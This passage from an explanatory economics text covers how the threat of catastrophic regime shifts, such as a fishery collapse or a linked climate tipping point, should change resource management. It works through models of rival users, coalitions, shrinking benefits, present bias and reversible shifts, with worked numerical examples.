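Suppose the fishery consists of separate bays of equal size, each with its own owner and fish. One event would wipe out the fish in every bay, and its hazard rate is 0.4(1 − s)², where s is now the average stock across the bays. The owners share only this danger. They can't take each other's fish, so they don't have the usual race to fish first.

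With ten bays, an owner who leaves an extra unit of fish pays the whole cost of doing so, but moves the average by only a tenth of a unit. Nine-tenths of the added safety goes to the neighbours. If each owner takes the others' stocks as given, the last term of the golden rule shrinks to a tenth of its size:

G1'(s) = r + λ(s) + (1/10)·λ'(s)·V1(s)/p.

| Number of owners | Stock each one holds |
|---|---|
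| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.445 |
| Very many | 0.40 |

A sole owner responds to this threat by holding far more fish than the baseline. Six owners hold about the baseline stock, as if no threat existed, and ten hold less. Each of the ten is responding sensibly to a hazard that looks nearly fixed to a single owner. But each bay is worth only 1.43 (in the same units as the whole fishery before), and it would be worth 2.49 if all ten held a stock of 0.73. Every owner would be better off even after paying for the extra fish. The same arithmetic applies to countries that emit greenhouse gases and to competing AI developers.

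### What rival users do

Real users often share the fish as well as the danger, so each must also guess how the others will respond. Economists study this with game theory. A standard starting point is Levhari and Mirman's "Great Fish War" (1980), in which several nations fish one stock and each chooses its catch knowing that the others are doing the same.

Fesselmeyer and Santugini add an event that no amount of fishing can bring on. Their example is a shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which would harm North Atlantic fish but which fishing has no known power to cause. In their model, stock left in the water is raised to a power α to give the next period's stock. Stocks are below 1, so a larger α means slower renewal: half a unit left behind grows to 0.71 if α is 0.5, but only to 0.57 if α is 0.8. If the event slows renewal, everyone fishes less beforehand to build up a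 buffer. (This differs from Case III because their nations value each extra fish less as the catch grows.)

However, the nations cut back too little. In an example with two nations and a discount factor of 0.95, the threat is a 10 percent chance each period that α rises permanently from 0.5 to 0.8. Without the threat, the nations together catch 69 percent of the stock each period, although 52.5 percent would be best for them jointly. With the threat, they catch 61 percent, but the joint best falls to 43 percent, so the gap widens. If the event instead makes the fish less valuable to eat, the nations fish more beforehand, but they increase their catch by less than a joint manager would, so the gap narrows.

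Fesselmeyer and Santugini expected the problem to be even worse if nations' conduct changed the chance of the event, because each nation would leave prevention to the others. Later models give more hopeful results in some circumstances.

Sakamoto (2013), in *A Dynamic Common-property Resource Problem with Potential Regime Shifts*, models a resource that any number of users can draw on and whose condition can shift repeatedly. The users value both what they take and what remains. When the hazard is fixed and users expect the next regime to be worse, they take a larger share of the stock each year. When the hazard falls as the stock grows, they take a smaller share the larger the stock is. Above a certain stock size, each user takes less than they would if no shift could happen, however bad the next regime may be.

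That caution is relative to how the same rivals would act without the threat, and without it they may take far too much. In Sakamoto's model without shifts, two users who give one-quarter weight to what they take and three-quarters to what remains each take three times the amount that would be best for both.

*Dynamic resource management under the risk of regime shifts* (Sakamoto 2014), the published version of the work, reports that this caution disappears as the stock becomes scarce, and users then exploit the resource more aggressively. Below a critical level, the stock shrinks, and shifts become more frequent as it does. A shift to a worse regime can raise the critical level above the current stock, so that a resource that was growing starts to decline. If the stock falls far enough, no later shift can reverse the decline.

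### Whether the users can keep an agreement

If users could bind themselves to a joint plan, they could act as a single manager and keep the stock at the level justified by a hazard that responds to their conduct. Fishing nations and polluting countries usually have no authority above them to enforce such a plan, so economists ask which agreements are stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving. In standard models, stable agreements have very few members, often fewer than real agreements have. Researchers call this the "puzzle of small coalitions".

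Miller and Nkuiya (2016), in *Coalition formation in fisheries with potential regime shift*, find that the threat of a shift changes the size of the agreement, and that the two questions in the table again matter:

- A fixed threat of slower growth may enlarge the agreement. In some conditions its members then catch less while outsiders catch more.
- A fixed threat of total collapse may break the agreement up. Former members catch more and outsiders catch less.
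- A responsive threat of either kind can sustain agreements with more than two members, and in some cases everyone joins.

They also find that the stable agreement may be smaller when the shift is larger, so the prospect of a worse disaster does not reliably lead users to cooperate.

Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014) studied pollution over two periods, where the chance of a shift rises with the pollution left from the first period. Full cooperation was possible in their model too, but only when conduct affected the hazard. This makes sense because a country that leaves the agreement and pollutes more then raises the danger to itself as well as to others.

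Walker and colleagues show how much such results can depend on the accounting. They add a risk of collapse to the Great Fish War, and this risk rises as the nations leave fewer fish. In their main case, the chance of collapse each period is 2 percent if the nations leave half of the carrying capacity in the water, 10 percent if they leave a tenth, and 100 percent if they leave a hundredth. When fish grow slowly and nations discount the future heavily, the best response to this risk can be to catch everything before the stock collapses. They call this "pre-emptive depletion", and it happens in a wider range of conditions when one nation has left the agreement than when all cooperate.

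Walker and colleagues first judged a nation's gain from leaving an agreement with the usual comparison of long-run incomes from staying and leaving. If leaving leads to pre-emptive depletion, the nation that left has no long-run income, so no nation wants to leave and an agreement among any number of nations is stable. But a nation that leaves also earns money while fishing the stock down. When they counted that income, full cooperation survived only between two nations, and only with a low enough discount rate and slow enough growth. The second calculation is more convincing because the quick profit from a large catch is what tempts a nation to leave.

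The prospects are better when the danger comes from a hidden threshold and users know that their present level of use is safe. Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds?*, prefers this kind of model to a hazard rate, under which the event eventually happens however careful people are. (The manager of the fishery held at 0.73, for example, only delays the collapse.) In Diekert's model, a user who tries for more keeps all of the extra consumption, while everyone bears the risk of crossing the threshold. But if what users already have is valuable enough, they can all do best by staying where they are, and the threat then leads to the jointly best outcome without enforcement.

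The same model has a second equilibrium in which everyone depletes the resource immediately. A user who expects this has no reason to hold back, so the expectation can cause the depletion even when preserving the resource forever would be best for everyone. Diekert finds that playing the cautious equilibrium is usually safer unless a user thinks the others are very likely to be aggressive. He also cites a laboratory experiment by Bochet and colleagues on a related game, in which participants failed to coordinate on the cautious outcome. He could not tell whether they had been allowed to talk to each other, which proved crucial in other experiments.

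## Treat an event that makes a worse one likelier as a first stage

The events considered so far did all their damage at once. Others do little harm when they happen but make a worse event more likely. If the Greenland ice sheet starts to disintegrate, for example, the sea rises over many centuries, but the meltwater may disrupt the Atlantic's overturning circulation much sooner. Polasky and colleagues solve only for a single shift, but they expect the same logic to work for a series of shifts, with a separate value function for each regime, one nested inside another. The two-stage fishery below is our own application of their method.

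### A fishery with two stages

Suppose a species of jellyfish may settle in the fishing grounds. In ordinary years it neither harms the fish nor slows their growth, but in an unusually warm year it multiplies and wipes them out for good. Without the jellyfish, warm years are harmless. The jellyfish arrive at a fixed hazard rate λ of 0.10 a year. After that, the fish collapse at a fixed hazard rate μ, also 0.10 a year. The average wait for a collapse therefore falls from 20 years to 10 when the jellyfish arrive.

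The manager has to solve this backward, because the cost of an arrival depends on how well the fishery can do afterward. With the jellyfish present, the manager faces Case I again, a fixed hazard of total collapse, so the best stock is 0.425 and a fishery held there is worth 1.629. A manager who has more fish than this when the jellyfish arrive sells the surplus at once, so

V2(s) = p·(s − 0.425) + 1.629.

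Before the arrival, the best stock stays at 0.475 because, as in Case III, an extra fish keeps its full sale value, p, when the event comes. Fishing down to 0.425 in advance would make the fishery worth 2.77, compared with 2.78 if the manager waits.

The arrival still cuts the fishery's value from 2.78 to 1.68 in a day, although no fish have died. That loss matters if the manager can delay the arrival. Suppose fish eat young jellyfish, so that the arrival hazard is 0.4(1 − s)², the steep function used earlier. The best stock then rises to about 0.66. Compared with holding 0.475, the manager gives up 0.185 in sales and gains 0.52 in value, mostly because the average wait for the jellyfish lengthens from nine years to about 22. With the same hazard function, an event that cut the carrying capacity by a quarter justified a stock of only 0.55.

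After the jellyfish arrive, the best policy depends on whether the manager can still prevent the collapse. With μ fixed, the manager fishes the stock down to 0.425. If a large stock also keeps settled jellyfish in check, so that μ is 0.4(1 − s)², the best stock after the arrival is 0.73, and the manager closes the fishery to let the stock rebuild. Fish left in the water beforehand shorten the dangerous rebuilding period, so each is worth about 1.36 when the jellyfish arrive. The best stock before the arrival therefore rises slightly, to 0.49, even if the manager can't keep the jellyfish out.

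### When selling takes time

The result that a fixed arrival hazard changes nothing depends on the manager being able to sell the whole stock immediately. If μ is 0.95 or more, the manager's best response is to sell every fish on the day the jellyfish arrive. The arrival then serves as a timely warning, and the collapse that follows destroys nothing. Few real systems allow this. Boats can only catch so much in a week, and no country can burn decades' worth of coal at once to profit from a clean atmosphere.

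Polasky and colleagues begin with a maximum catch rate and then let it grow without limit. If the maximum is kept, the collapse may come while the manager is still catching the surplus, so an extra fish is worth less than p after the arrival. The correction to the golden rule then becomes positive, and the best stock before the arrival falls. In the table, jellyfish arrive at a fixed rate of 0.10, and the catch is limited to 0.30 a year, about a fifth above normal.

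| Collapse hazard after arrival | Best stock after arrival | Best stock before, immediate sale | Best stock before, limited catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.475 | 0.473 |
| 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.475 | 0.448 |

With a collapse hazard of 0.10, fishing down the surplus takes about a year and the average wait for a collapse is ten years, so the limit hardly matters. With a hazard of 0.50, fishing it down takes about three years, which is longer than the average wait of two. If the manager could sell nothing after the jellyfish arrived, the best stock beforehand would be 0.425, the same as if the jellyfish had killed the fish.

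Slow sales affect the case for keeping the jellyfish out much less. They make each extra fish worth less after the arrival, but they also increase the loss from the arrival. With the steep arrival hazard and a collapse hazard of 0.50, the best stock is about 0.71 with or without the sales limit.

### Linked tipping points in climate models

Climate economists have applied the same backward method to tipping points, the levels of warming at which part of the climate system changes state. Two groups added several tipping points to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. A planner in DICE divides output among consumption, investment and cutting emissions. Both groups report their results as a price on carbon dioxide, which reflects the future damage from emitting one more tonne.

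In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) model three tipping points. One raises the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 5°C. Another halves the rate at which natural sinks remove the gas. The last makes economic damage grow with the cube of temperature instead of the square. Each has an unknown temperature threshold. The first two bring more warming, which makes crossing the remaining thresholds more likely. Each event may or may not have happened, so there are eight possible worlds. Lemoine and Traeger solve first for the world where all three have happened and work back to the present.

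The three tipping points together raise the best carbon tax for 2015 from $5.7 to $11 a ton. Taken one at a time, they add $2.4, $1.5 and $1.1, which sum to nearly the same increase. Lemoine and Traeger conclude in their abstract that interactions are "not crucial for policy", but their later discussion gives a reason to think they matter more. A tax that lowers the risk of one event also lowers the risk of the others, so the joint effect of unconnected events should be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Instead, the joint effect is 5 percent larger than that sum in 2015 and 30 percent larger in 2050. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), also reports that the tipping points raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 percent.

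Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, model direct links between five parts of the climate system: the Atlantic circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño cycle. Their triggers are random. Above 1°C of warming, the hazard rate for each event is

b·(1 + f)·(T − 1),

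where T is warming in degrees and b is a basic rate taken from a survey of experts. The term f adds up the effects of whatever has already tipped, and it can be negative. For the Atlantic circulation b is 0.063 percent a year, so at 3°C, with nothing else tipped, the hazard is about 0.13 percent a year.

The table compares carbon prices per tonne. For Lemoine and Traeger, the column without links shows the sum of the separate effects. Their 2050 figure in that column follows from the 30 percent they report.

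| Model and year | No tipping points | Tipping points without links | With links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger, 2015 | $5.7 | $10.7 | $11 |
| Lemoine and Traeger, 2050 | $15.3 | about $26 | $29.7 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2010 | $36 | $109 | $116 |

Cai and colleagues report a nearly eightfold increase in the carbon price, from $15 to $116, but part of it comes from a change in preferences rather than from tipping points. They replaced DICE's standard preferences with ones that treat dislike of risk separately from the wish for steady consumption over time, and this alone raised the price from $15 to $36. Under the standard preferences, the five linked tipping points raise it only from $15 to $28. Varying the assumed damages and speeds of tipping moves the price between $50 and $166. A later estimate of the increase from eight tipping points was lower still, at 25 percent or more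 on top of a US figure of $51, according to Inside Climate News' *New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points*.

The links themselves add only $7. Cai and colleagues attribute this to cautious assumptions about how strong the links are. The links also have little effect under the best policy because it prevents most of the first events that could make others likelier. Under that policy, two or more events happen by 2100 in fewer than 1 percent of the simulated futures, compared with about 12 percent on the baseline temperature path.

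An average over thousands of futures doesn't show what happens when a first stage occurs. Greenland's ice takes 1,500 years to melt in the model, so discounting removes most of its direct cost. But Greenland's tipping makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation likelier, and that collapse cuts world output by 15 percent within 50 years. The carbon price jumps when Greenland tips, because the planner can still lower the chance of the Atlantic collapse. The manager who closes the fishery after the jellyfish arrive is in the same position. When the Atlantic circulation tips, the price drops sharply, because the planner can no longer prevent the largest loss. The planner in this model can cut emissions overnight, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A real government that waited for Greenland to tip would take longer to cut them.

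### Threats that share only a budget

The right policy for one event can depend on another even when neither changes the other's hazard. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one alone would be worth the cost. Society pays once to reduce a hazard in that paper's model, whereas in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) it can adjust its effort continuously.

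In Tsur and Zemel's model, each threat has its own kind of pollution, and society spends part of its income of 1 on limiting them. The hazard of each event is proportional to its pollution. Events can recur, and each occurrence permanently makes consumption worth less. Tsur and Zemel compare a low-damage threat with one whose damage parameter is ten times as large. This parameter combines the event's severity with how sensitive its hazard is to pollution.

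| Threats present | Long-run spending on each |
|---|---|
| One low-damage | 0.40 |
| One high-damage | 0.50 |
| Two low-damage | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Two high-damage | 0.49 and 0.49 |
| One of each | 0.30 on the low-damage threat, 0.50 on the high-damage threat |

A second threat increases what society loses by neglecting prevention. But paying to prevent both threats leaves less to consume, and each further cut in consumption hurts more. When the high-damage threat appears, society eliminates it and lets pollution from the low-damage threat double.

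This is sensible for independent threats, the only kind in the model. If the low-damage event also made the high-damage one more likely, part of the money spent guarding against it would protect against the larger disaster. An analyst who overlooked the link could cut the budget for guarding against the event that leads to the worst outcome.

### How to recognise a first stage

An event is a first stage if it shortens the expected wait for something worse. The jellyfish's arrival cuts the expected wait for a collapse from 20 years to 10. If the jellyfish only tore the nets, causing a one-off loss of 0.25, or about a year's catch, the steep arrival hazard would justify keeping a fish stock of 0.49. It justifies 0.66 when the jellyfish look harmless but make a collapse possible.

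Even a small increase in the hazard can matter. A rise from zero to 0.015 a year harms the fishery about as much as losing a quarter of its carrying capacity, even though the average wait for a catastrophe is still 67 years. So a few quiet years after an event are weak evidence that it did harm without making a worse one more likely.

An event can also be mistaken for a first stage because it came before a worse one without causing it. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review, uses a distinction from Klose and colleagues between two patterns. In a domino cascade, one system's tipping sets off the next. In a two-phase cascade, two systems tip in turn as the same pressure keeps building, and the earlier tipping need not cause the later one. If warm water brings jellyfish one year and disease a few years later, keeping out the jellyfish may do nothing to prevent the disease.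 An early event can also merely reveal an existing danger. The manager should then revise the estimate of the hazard, but preventing the event would not have made the fishery safer. To tell whether an event is a first stage, the manager has to compare the wait until the worse event with and without the earlier one, under the same outside conditions.

The worse event may happen somewhere else. *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts* (2025) warns that links between distant systems can cause good local management to fail. For example, a manager whose fish are safe from the jellyfish might call them a nuisance while they drift toward a neighbour's bay, where they could harm the fish.

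In the model by Cai and colleagues, the tipping of Greenland's ice makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely, but an Atlantic collapse that comes first makes Greenland's tipping less likely. Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unclear. The experts Cai and colleagues drew on disagreed about whether the loss of West Antarctic ice would raise or lower the chance of an Atlantic collapse. The model uses their average answer, a small increase, and leaves out the disagreement.

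## Check whether extra use brings shrinking benefits

The fishery example has so far assumed that every fish sells at the same price, however large the catch, which is true for few users. A village that lives on its own catch badly needs the first hundred fish and could do without the last hundred, and a fleet that doubles its landings usually lowers the price. Polasky and colleagues found that a fixed hazard of slower growth leaves the best policy unchanged when the price is constant. Ren and Polasky show that when benefits shrink with extra use, the same hazard can justify either a larger stock or a smaller one.

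### How quickly benefits shrink

Economists measure how quickly the benefit of extra use shrinks with a number called relative risk aversion, written γ. If the catch rises by 1 percent, the value of one more fish falls by about γ percent. When γ is 0, every fish is worth the same. When γ is 1, doubling the catch halves the value of another fish, and when γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. If the catch is h, one more fish is worth h^(−γ).

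The name comes from the study of gambles, but γ also measures how much someone dislikes uneven consumption over time. Its inverse, 1/γ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing someone is to shift consumption from one year to another. A manager with a γ of 0.5 accepts uneven catches for a modest gain in the total, while one with a γ of 4 wants nearly the same catch every year.

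### A fishery with two seasons left

*Essays on Natural Resources Management with Potential Regime Shift* (Ren, 2014) starts with a manager who has only two seasons to fish. The manager decides how much to catch in the first season, and the remaining fish multiply. An event may then reduce their growth. In the second season, the manager catches all the fish.

For example, suppose the manager starts with one unit of fish. Each unit left in the water becomes 2 units by the second season, or 1 if the event happens. The chance of the event is one half whatever the manager does. The discount factor is 0.98, so a benefit next season counts for 2 percent less than the same benefit now.

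| γ | Share left in the water, no threat | Share left in the water, with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The event halves the number of fish that each saved unit produces, which is a reason to save less. But it also halves the second season's catch, so each fish caught that season is worth 2^γ times as much. A saved unit is therefore worth 2^γ/2 times what it would have been worth without the event. This factor is 0.71 when γ is 0.5, 1 when γ is 1, and 2 when γ is 2. The manager saves less when γ is 0.5 and more when γ is 2.

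Ren calls these two forces the investment effect and the consumption smoothing effect. Household saving involves the same tension, because a fall in interest rates makes saving less rewarding but also makes people poorer later, which is a reason to save more. A third force, the risk reduction effect, is the same reason for caution that applied with a responsive hazard and a constant price.

To combine the three, Ren writes the expected damage from the threat as

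d(s) = λ(s)·[u(normal catch) − u(reduced catch)],

where s is the stock left after the first season and u is the benefit from a catch. If the damage grows with the stock, every extra fish saved adds to the expected loss and the manager should save less. Working out the slope of d(s) for a small event gives a condition for aggressive use:

ξR > (γ + θ)·ξh.

When the growth parameter falls by 1 percent, the return on a saved unit falls by ξR percent and the second catch falls by ξh percent. The responsiveness of the hazard, θ, is the percentage by which the hazard falls when the manager saves enough extra fish to raise the second catch by 1 percent. The left side is the investment effect. On the right side, γ·ξh is consumption smoothing and θ·ξh is risk reduction. In the example, ξR and ξh are both 1 and the hazard is fixed, so aggressive use is best whenever γ is below 1.

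### When fishing continues indefinitely

When there is no last season, a manager who finds too many fish in the water after the event can sell the surplus gradually. The unsold fish earn the poorer return until then, so the investment effect builds up over several years. Ren shows that, with a discount factor of 0.98, this multiplies the effect by 1/(1 − 0.98κ), where κ is the share of a surplus that remains after one year under the best policy. For a stock that grows by up to 20 percent a year, κ is about 0.88 when γ is 1, which makes the investment effect about seven times as strong as in a single season.

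A higher γ makes the manager sell the surplus more slowly, which raises κ and strengthens the investment effect. It also strengthens consumption smoothing, which grows in proportion to γ without limit, while the multiplier cannot exceed 50 at this discount factor. Precaution is therefore always warranted when γ is high enough. When γ is close to zero and the hazard is fixed, consumption smoothing almost vanishes and the investment effect outweighs it.

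If the hazard depends on the stock, the best policy can switch from precaution to aggressive use and back as γ rises. Risk reduction does not depend on γ, so at very low values of γ it may outweigh the investment effect and favor precaution. As γ rises, the investment effect at first grows faster than consumption smoothing and can make aggressive use best. Eventually consumption smoothing overtakes the investment effect, and precaution becomes best again.

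### The simulations

Ren then solved the model numerically to see whether aggressive use is best under realistic conditions. The discount factor was 0.98, the hazard was 10 percent per period at the no-threat stock, and the event cut either the carrying capacity or the growth rate by 5 percent. The growth rate, which is the yearly percentage growth of a very small population, was set at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, covering most of the range for marine fish. γ ranged from 0 to 3. In the least responsive case the hazard was fixed, and in the most responsive case a 1 percent larger stock lowered it by 2 percent.

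When the event cut the carrying capacity, aggressive use was best for many of these combinations. If the hazard was fixed, it was best for γ below 2. If the hazard depended on the stock, it was best mainly for slow-growing stocks whose hazard responded weakly. For example, when γ is 1 and the event is small, aggressive use can be best only if a 1 percent larger stock lowers the hazard by less than about 2.1 percent for the slow growers, 0.6 percent for the middle group and 0.3 percent for the fast growers. Precaution was always best once γ was high enough.

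When the event cut the growth rate, precaution was nearly always best. The exception was a very slow-growing stock with a fixed hazard and a γ below about 0.4.

Ren also followed one slow-growing fishery over time, with γ at 1 and a hazard that responded only weakly to the stock. When the threat was a lower carrying capacity, the best policy was to run down the stock, even though this raised the hazard above 10 percent. Having fewer surplus fish when the event occurred was worth more than delaying it further. When the threat was a lower growth rate, the best policy was to build up the stock, which lowered the hazard.

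### Why the two cuts differ

Both cuts reduce growth by about the same amount, but they change the return on an extra fish in very different ways. The table shows a stock with a growth rate of 0.2 and a carrying capacity of 100.

| | Before the event | Carrying capacity cut by 5% | Growth rate cut by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth at a stock of 44.9 | 4.95 | 4.74 | 4.70 |
| Extra yearly growth from one more unit | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
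| Best stock | 44.9 | 42.7 | 44.6 |

A lower growth rate slows growth by the same proportion at every stock size. Before the event, one more unit of fish added only 0.020 units a year, so losing a twentieth of that hardly matters. After the event, the manager has nearly the right number of fish but a smaller yearly catch, so fish are scarce and any saved beforehand are useful.

When carrying capacity falls, the same number of fish are more crowded. Crowding harms a large population much more than a small one, so the return on the last fish falls by almost half. The manager now has about two units of fish too many and catches the excess. During that time, the catch can be higher than it was before the event, and extra fish are worth little because the manager is already selling a surplus.

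The rule from the fishery with a constant price can express this exactly. That rule compares the marginal value of the stock after the event with the price today. When benefits shrink, the marginal value equals the worth of the last fish caught, h^(−γ). Write h1 for the catch just before the event and h2 for the best catch just after it. Under a fixed hazard, the golden rule becomes

G1'(s) = r + λ·[1 − (h1/h2)^γ].

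If the catch jumps when the event happens, the correction is positive and the best stock beforehand is smaller, but if the catch drops, the best stock is larger. A manager can therefore judge whether the best stock is smaller or larger by asking whether people would fish more or less the day after the event.

The table shows the best stocks under the rule for the fishery used throughout, with a discount rate of 0.05, a baseline stock of 0.475 and a fixed hazard of 0.10. In one column, the carrying capacity falls from 1 to 0.75, and in the other, growth falls by a quarter at every stock.

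| γ | Carrying capacity cut by a quarter | Growth rate cut by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.481 |
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 0.490 | 0.533 |

The dividing line at a γ of 2 is exact for this growth function. At that value, the best policy after the event is to catch a fixed share of the stock each year, equal to half the sum of the growth rate and the discount rate, or 0.525 here. Carrying capacity is not in the formula, so cutting it does not change the catch on the day of the event. The fishery loses the same amount of value whatever its stock, so the best stock beforehand stays at the baseline. But a lower growth rate reduces the share to 0.40, and the sudden scarcity justifies saving beforehand.

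More aggressive use is therefore best in some realistic cases, but only by a small amount. Losing a quarter of the carrying capacity lowers the best stock by at most about 1 percent in this table. Even with a hazard of 1 a year, the best stock for a γ of 1 would fall only to about 0.45. A hazard that falls as the stock rises easily outweighs this effect. With the steep hazard function used earlier, 0.4(1 − s)², the best stock for a γ of 1 is about 0.55, much the same as when the price was constant.

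De Zeeuw and He (2017), in *Managing a renewable resource facing the risk of a regime shift*, reach a similar conclusion for an event that lowers the carrying capacity. They find that a hazard that responds to the stock favors precaution, while the adjustments needed after the shift can favor more or less caution, depending on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The overall effect is ambiguous, but it favors precaution if an extra unit of stock lowers the hazard by enough. So an aggressive policy needs evidence that the event mainly worsens crowding, that users tolerate uneven catches, and that restraint would do little to delay the event.

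The second of these is hard to establish. The estimates that Ren cites, all from American data, fall on both sides of 2. A study of national accounts implies a γ between about 0.5 and 2, and one of responses to capital income taxes implies about 0.4 to 0.65. A household survey implies 1 to 1.25 for bondholders and 2.5 to 3.3 for stockholders. These figures describe total household spending, whereas people in Ren's model consume only the catch. The right γ for a real fishery depends on what else its users have. It is near zero for a small fleet selling into a world market and probably high for an isolated village. A village with savings or other work can keep its spending steady when the catch falls, so it has less need to store wealth as fish.

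### Managers who favour the present

All these calculations assume that the manager discounts the future at a steady rate, but many people do not, a pattern economists call present bias. They may prefer one fish today to two next year, yet be willing to wait from year ten to year eleven for the second fish. When year ten arrives, they no longer want to wait.

*Time-consistent renewable resource management with present bias and regime shifts* (Arvaniti, Krishnamurthy and Crépin, 2023) studies a regulator with present bias. The regulator weights benefits now by 1 and later benefits by bδ, bδ², bδ³ and so on, where δ is the ordinary discount factor and b is below 1. If b is 0.7 and δ is 0.98, next year counts for about 31 percent less than this year, but each year after that counts for only 2 percent less than the one before. Today's regulator would like next year's regulator to conserve the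 resource, but cannot stop that regulator, who will have the same bias, from using more of it. The model treats them as separate players in a game, each choosing a catch while anticipating what the later ones will do.

A regulator who cares less about the future wants to catch more now, but one who anticipates a successor also has a reason to leave more fish, because this influences how many the successor passes on. Arvaniti and colleagues prove that the successor passes on only some of any extra fish, so the wish to catch more now is stronger, and greater bias always means a larger catch. This result predicts how biased regulators will act, but it doesn't make the larger catch good policy, since each regulator would prefer that later ones took less.

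Their other main result concerns a known threshold below which the stock grows much more slowly. Raising the threshold, which makes the slow-growth region larger, increases the catch. They point out that this also holds for a regulator with no present bias, so present bias doesn't explain it, contrary to To (2026) in *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis*. The result depends on Arvaniti and colleagues' assumption that saving is less productive when the threshold is higher, which is the investment effect again, built into the growth function.

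That assumption is doubtful close to a sharp threshold, where a few more fish can restore fast growth and saving is unusually productive. Their model includes random growth, which blurs the threshold and makes the assumption easier to accept. The behavioural evidence they review is mixed. They see the rapid growth of resource use since the Second World War as fitting their result, although much of that use involves many competing users and no regulator. In laboratory experiments, groups that shared a resource often became more careful when they knew it could shift.

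### Shifts that people can reverse

In most of the models so far, the event is permanent. If the system can recover, the manager also has to decide how much restraint a recovery justifies.

*Optimal management with reversible regime shifts* (Baggio and Fackler, 2016) models a fishery that switches between two regimes at random times, including cases where the manager cannot observe which regime it is in. According to To, the possibility of a shift makes the best policy more cautious when the price is constant, but in Kvamsdal's later model, which has shrinking benefits, it can make the policy either more or less cautious. With shrinking benefits, the effect on caution seems to remain ambiguous even when shifts are reversible.

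One model replaces the random event with a tipping point at a known stock size. Above it the stock grows at the normal rate, and below it at a fixed fraction of that rate. If the manager would keep the stock above the tipping point anyway, the threat changes nothing. If the manager would otherwise choose a stock below it, and fast growth is valuable enough, the manager lets the stock fall only to the tipping point, slowing the catch on the way down.

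A manager who starts below the tipping point can fish lightly until the stock recovers. To calls this policy "austere" rather than precautionary, because nothing in the model is uncertain and so there is no risk to guard against. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how long it must last. The manager's own calculation may produce a second, lower critical stock, below which recovery is still possible but too distant to be worth the wait, so the manager does better by accepting slow growth permanently.

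Suppose the price is constant, the tipping point is 0.5 in the fishery with a discount rate of 0.05, and growth below it is only 2 percent of normal. A fishery held at 0.5 is worth 5. From a stock of 0.3, the manager would have to stop fishing for about 42 years, which makes recovery worth 0.60 today. Selling all the fish immediately would bring 0.30, so waiting is better. From a stock of 0.2, recovery takes about 69 years and is worth 0.16, while the fish would sell for 0.20, so selling is better. Recovery is worthwhile only from stocks above about 0.22. If growth below the tipping point were half the normal rate, recovery would be worthwhile from any stock. A more severe loss of growth can therefore make a manager less willing to repair the damage, because the repair takes longer.

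Many ecosystems also show hysteresis, meaning the stock must rise well above the point where it collapsed before fast growth returns. Suppose the fishery tips at 0.5 but recovers only at 0.9. With the same 2 percent growth, waiting for recovery is worthwhile only if the stock is above about 0.81. A manager who lets the stock slip slightly below 0.5 would therefore do best to sell everything, so the stock would never recover even though it could.

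This can also happen with shrinking benefits, as To proves, though the manager then settles for a small permanent catch. Northwest Atlantic cod may be a real example. They collapsed in the early 1990s and recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016, but their numbers have since levelled off despite more than three decades of restricted fishing. Because the model has no random variation, its manager can safely hold the stock exactly at the tipping point. Real stocks vary from year to year, so a real manager who faces hysteresis has good reason to stay some distance above it.

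## Divide effort between prevention and preparation

In the fishery, fish left in the water can make the event less likely, and they are also what the manager has left afterward. Because the same fish serve both purposes, the manager's only choice is whether to keep a larger stock or a smaller one. Many people who face a catastrophe can choose prevention and preparation separately. A fishing village can prevent by catching less, which makes a collapse less likely, and prepare by building an inland fish farm to live on if the wild fish die. A threat may call for more of one and less of the other, so there is no longer a single answer to whether people should be more cautious or less.

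### An economy that can save and can burn less carbon

*Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2013) separates prevention from preparation in a model of the world economy. A planner divides output between consumption, C, and investment in capital, K, such as machines and buildings. Production burns fossil fuel, which adds to the carbon in the air, P. At an unknown date the climate tips, and from then on the same capital, labour and energy produce a fifth less. The hazard rate of tipping, H(P), rises with the carbon in the air. In the simplest version of the model, carbon does no other harm, so burning less fuel is pure prevention. Saving is pure preparation, because extra capital does not lower the hazard.

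Let U(C) be the welfare that people get from consuming C, and Y(K) the output left after paying for energy and replacing worn-out capital. The planner discounts future welfare at a rate ρ, here 1.4 percent a year. The value function before the event then satisfies

ρ·V1(K, P) = max { U(C) + V1_K·[Y(K) − C] + V1_P·[change in carbon] + H(P)·[V2(K) − V1(K, P)] },

where V1_K and V1_P are what one more unit of capital or carbon adds to V1. The planner chooses consumption and energy use. The last unit of output must be worth the same whether people consume it or invest it, so V1_K = U'(C).

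Adding one unit of capital at the long-run target, where capital and carbon are steady, works like adding one unit of fish. It gives ρ·U'(C) = Y'(K)·U'(C) + H(P)·[V2'(K) − U'(C)], and dividing by U'(C) leaves

Y'(K) = ρ − θ, with θ = H(P)·(V2'(K)/U'(C) − 1).

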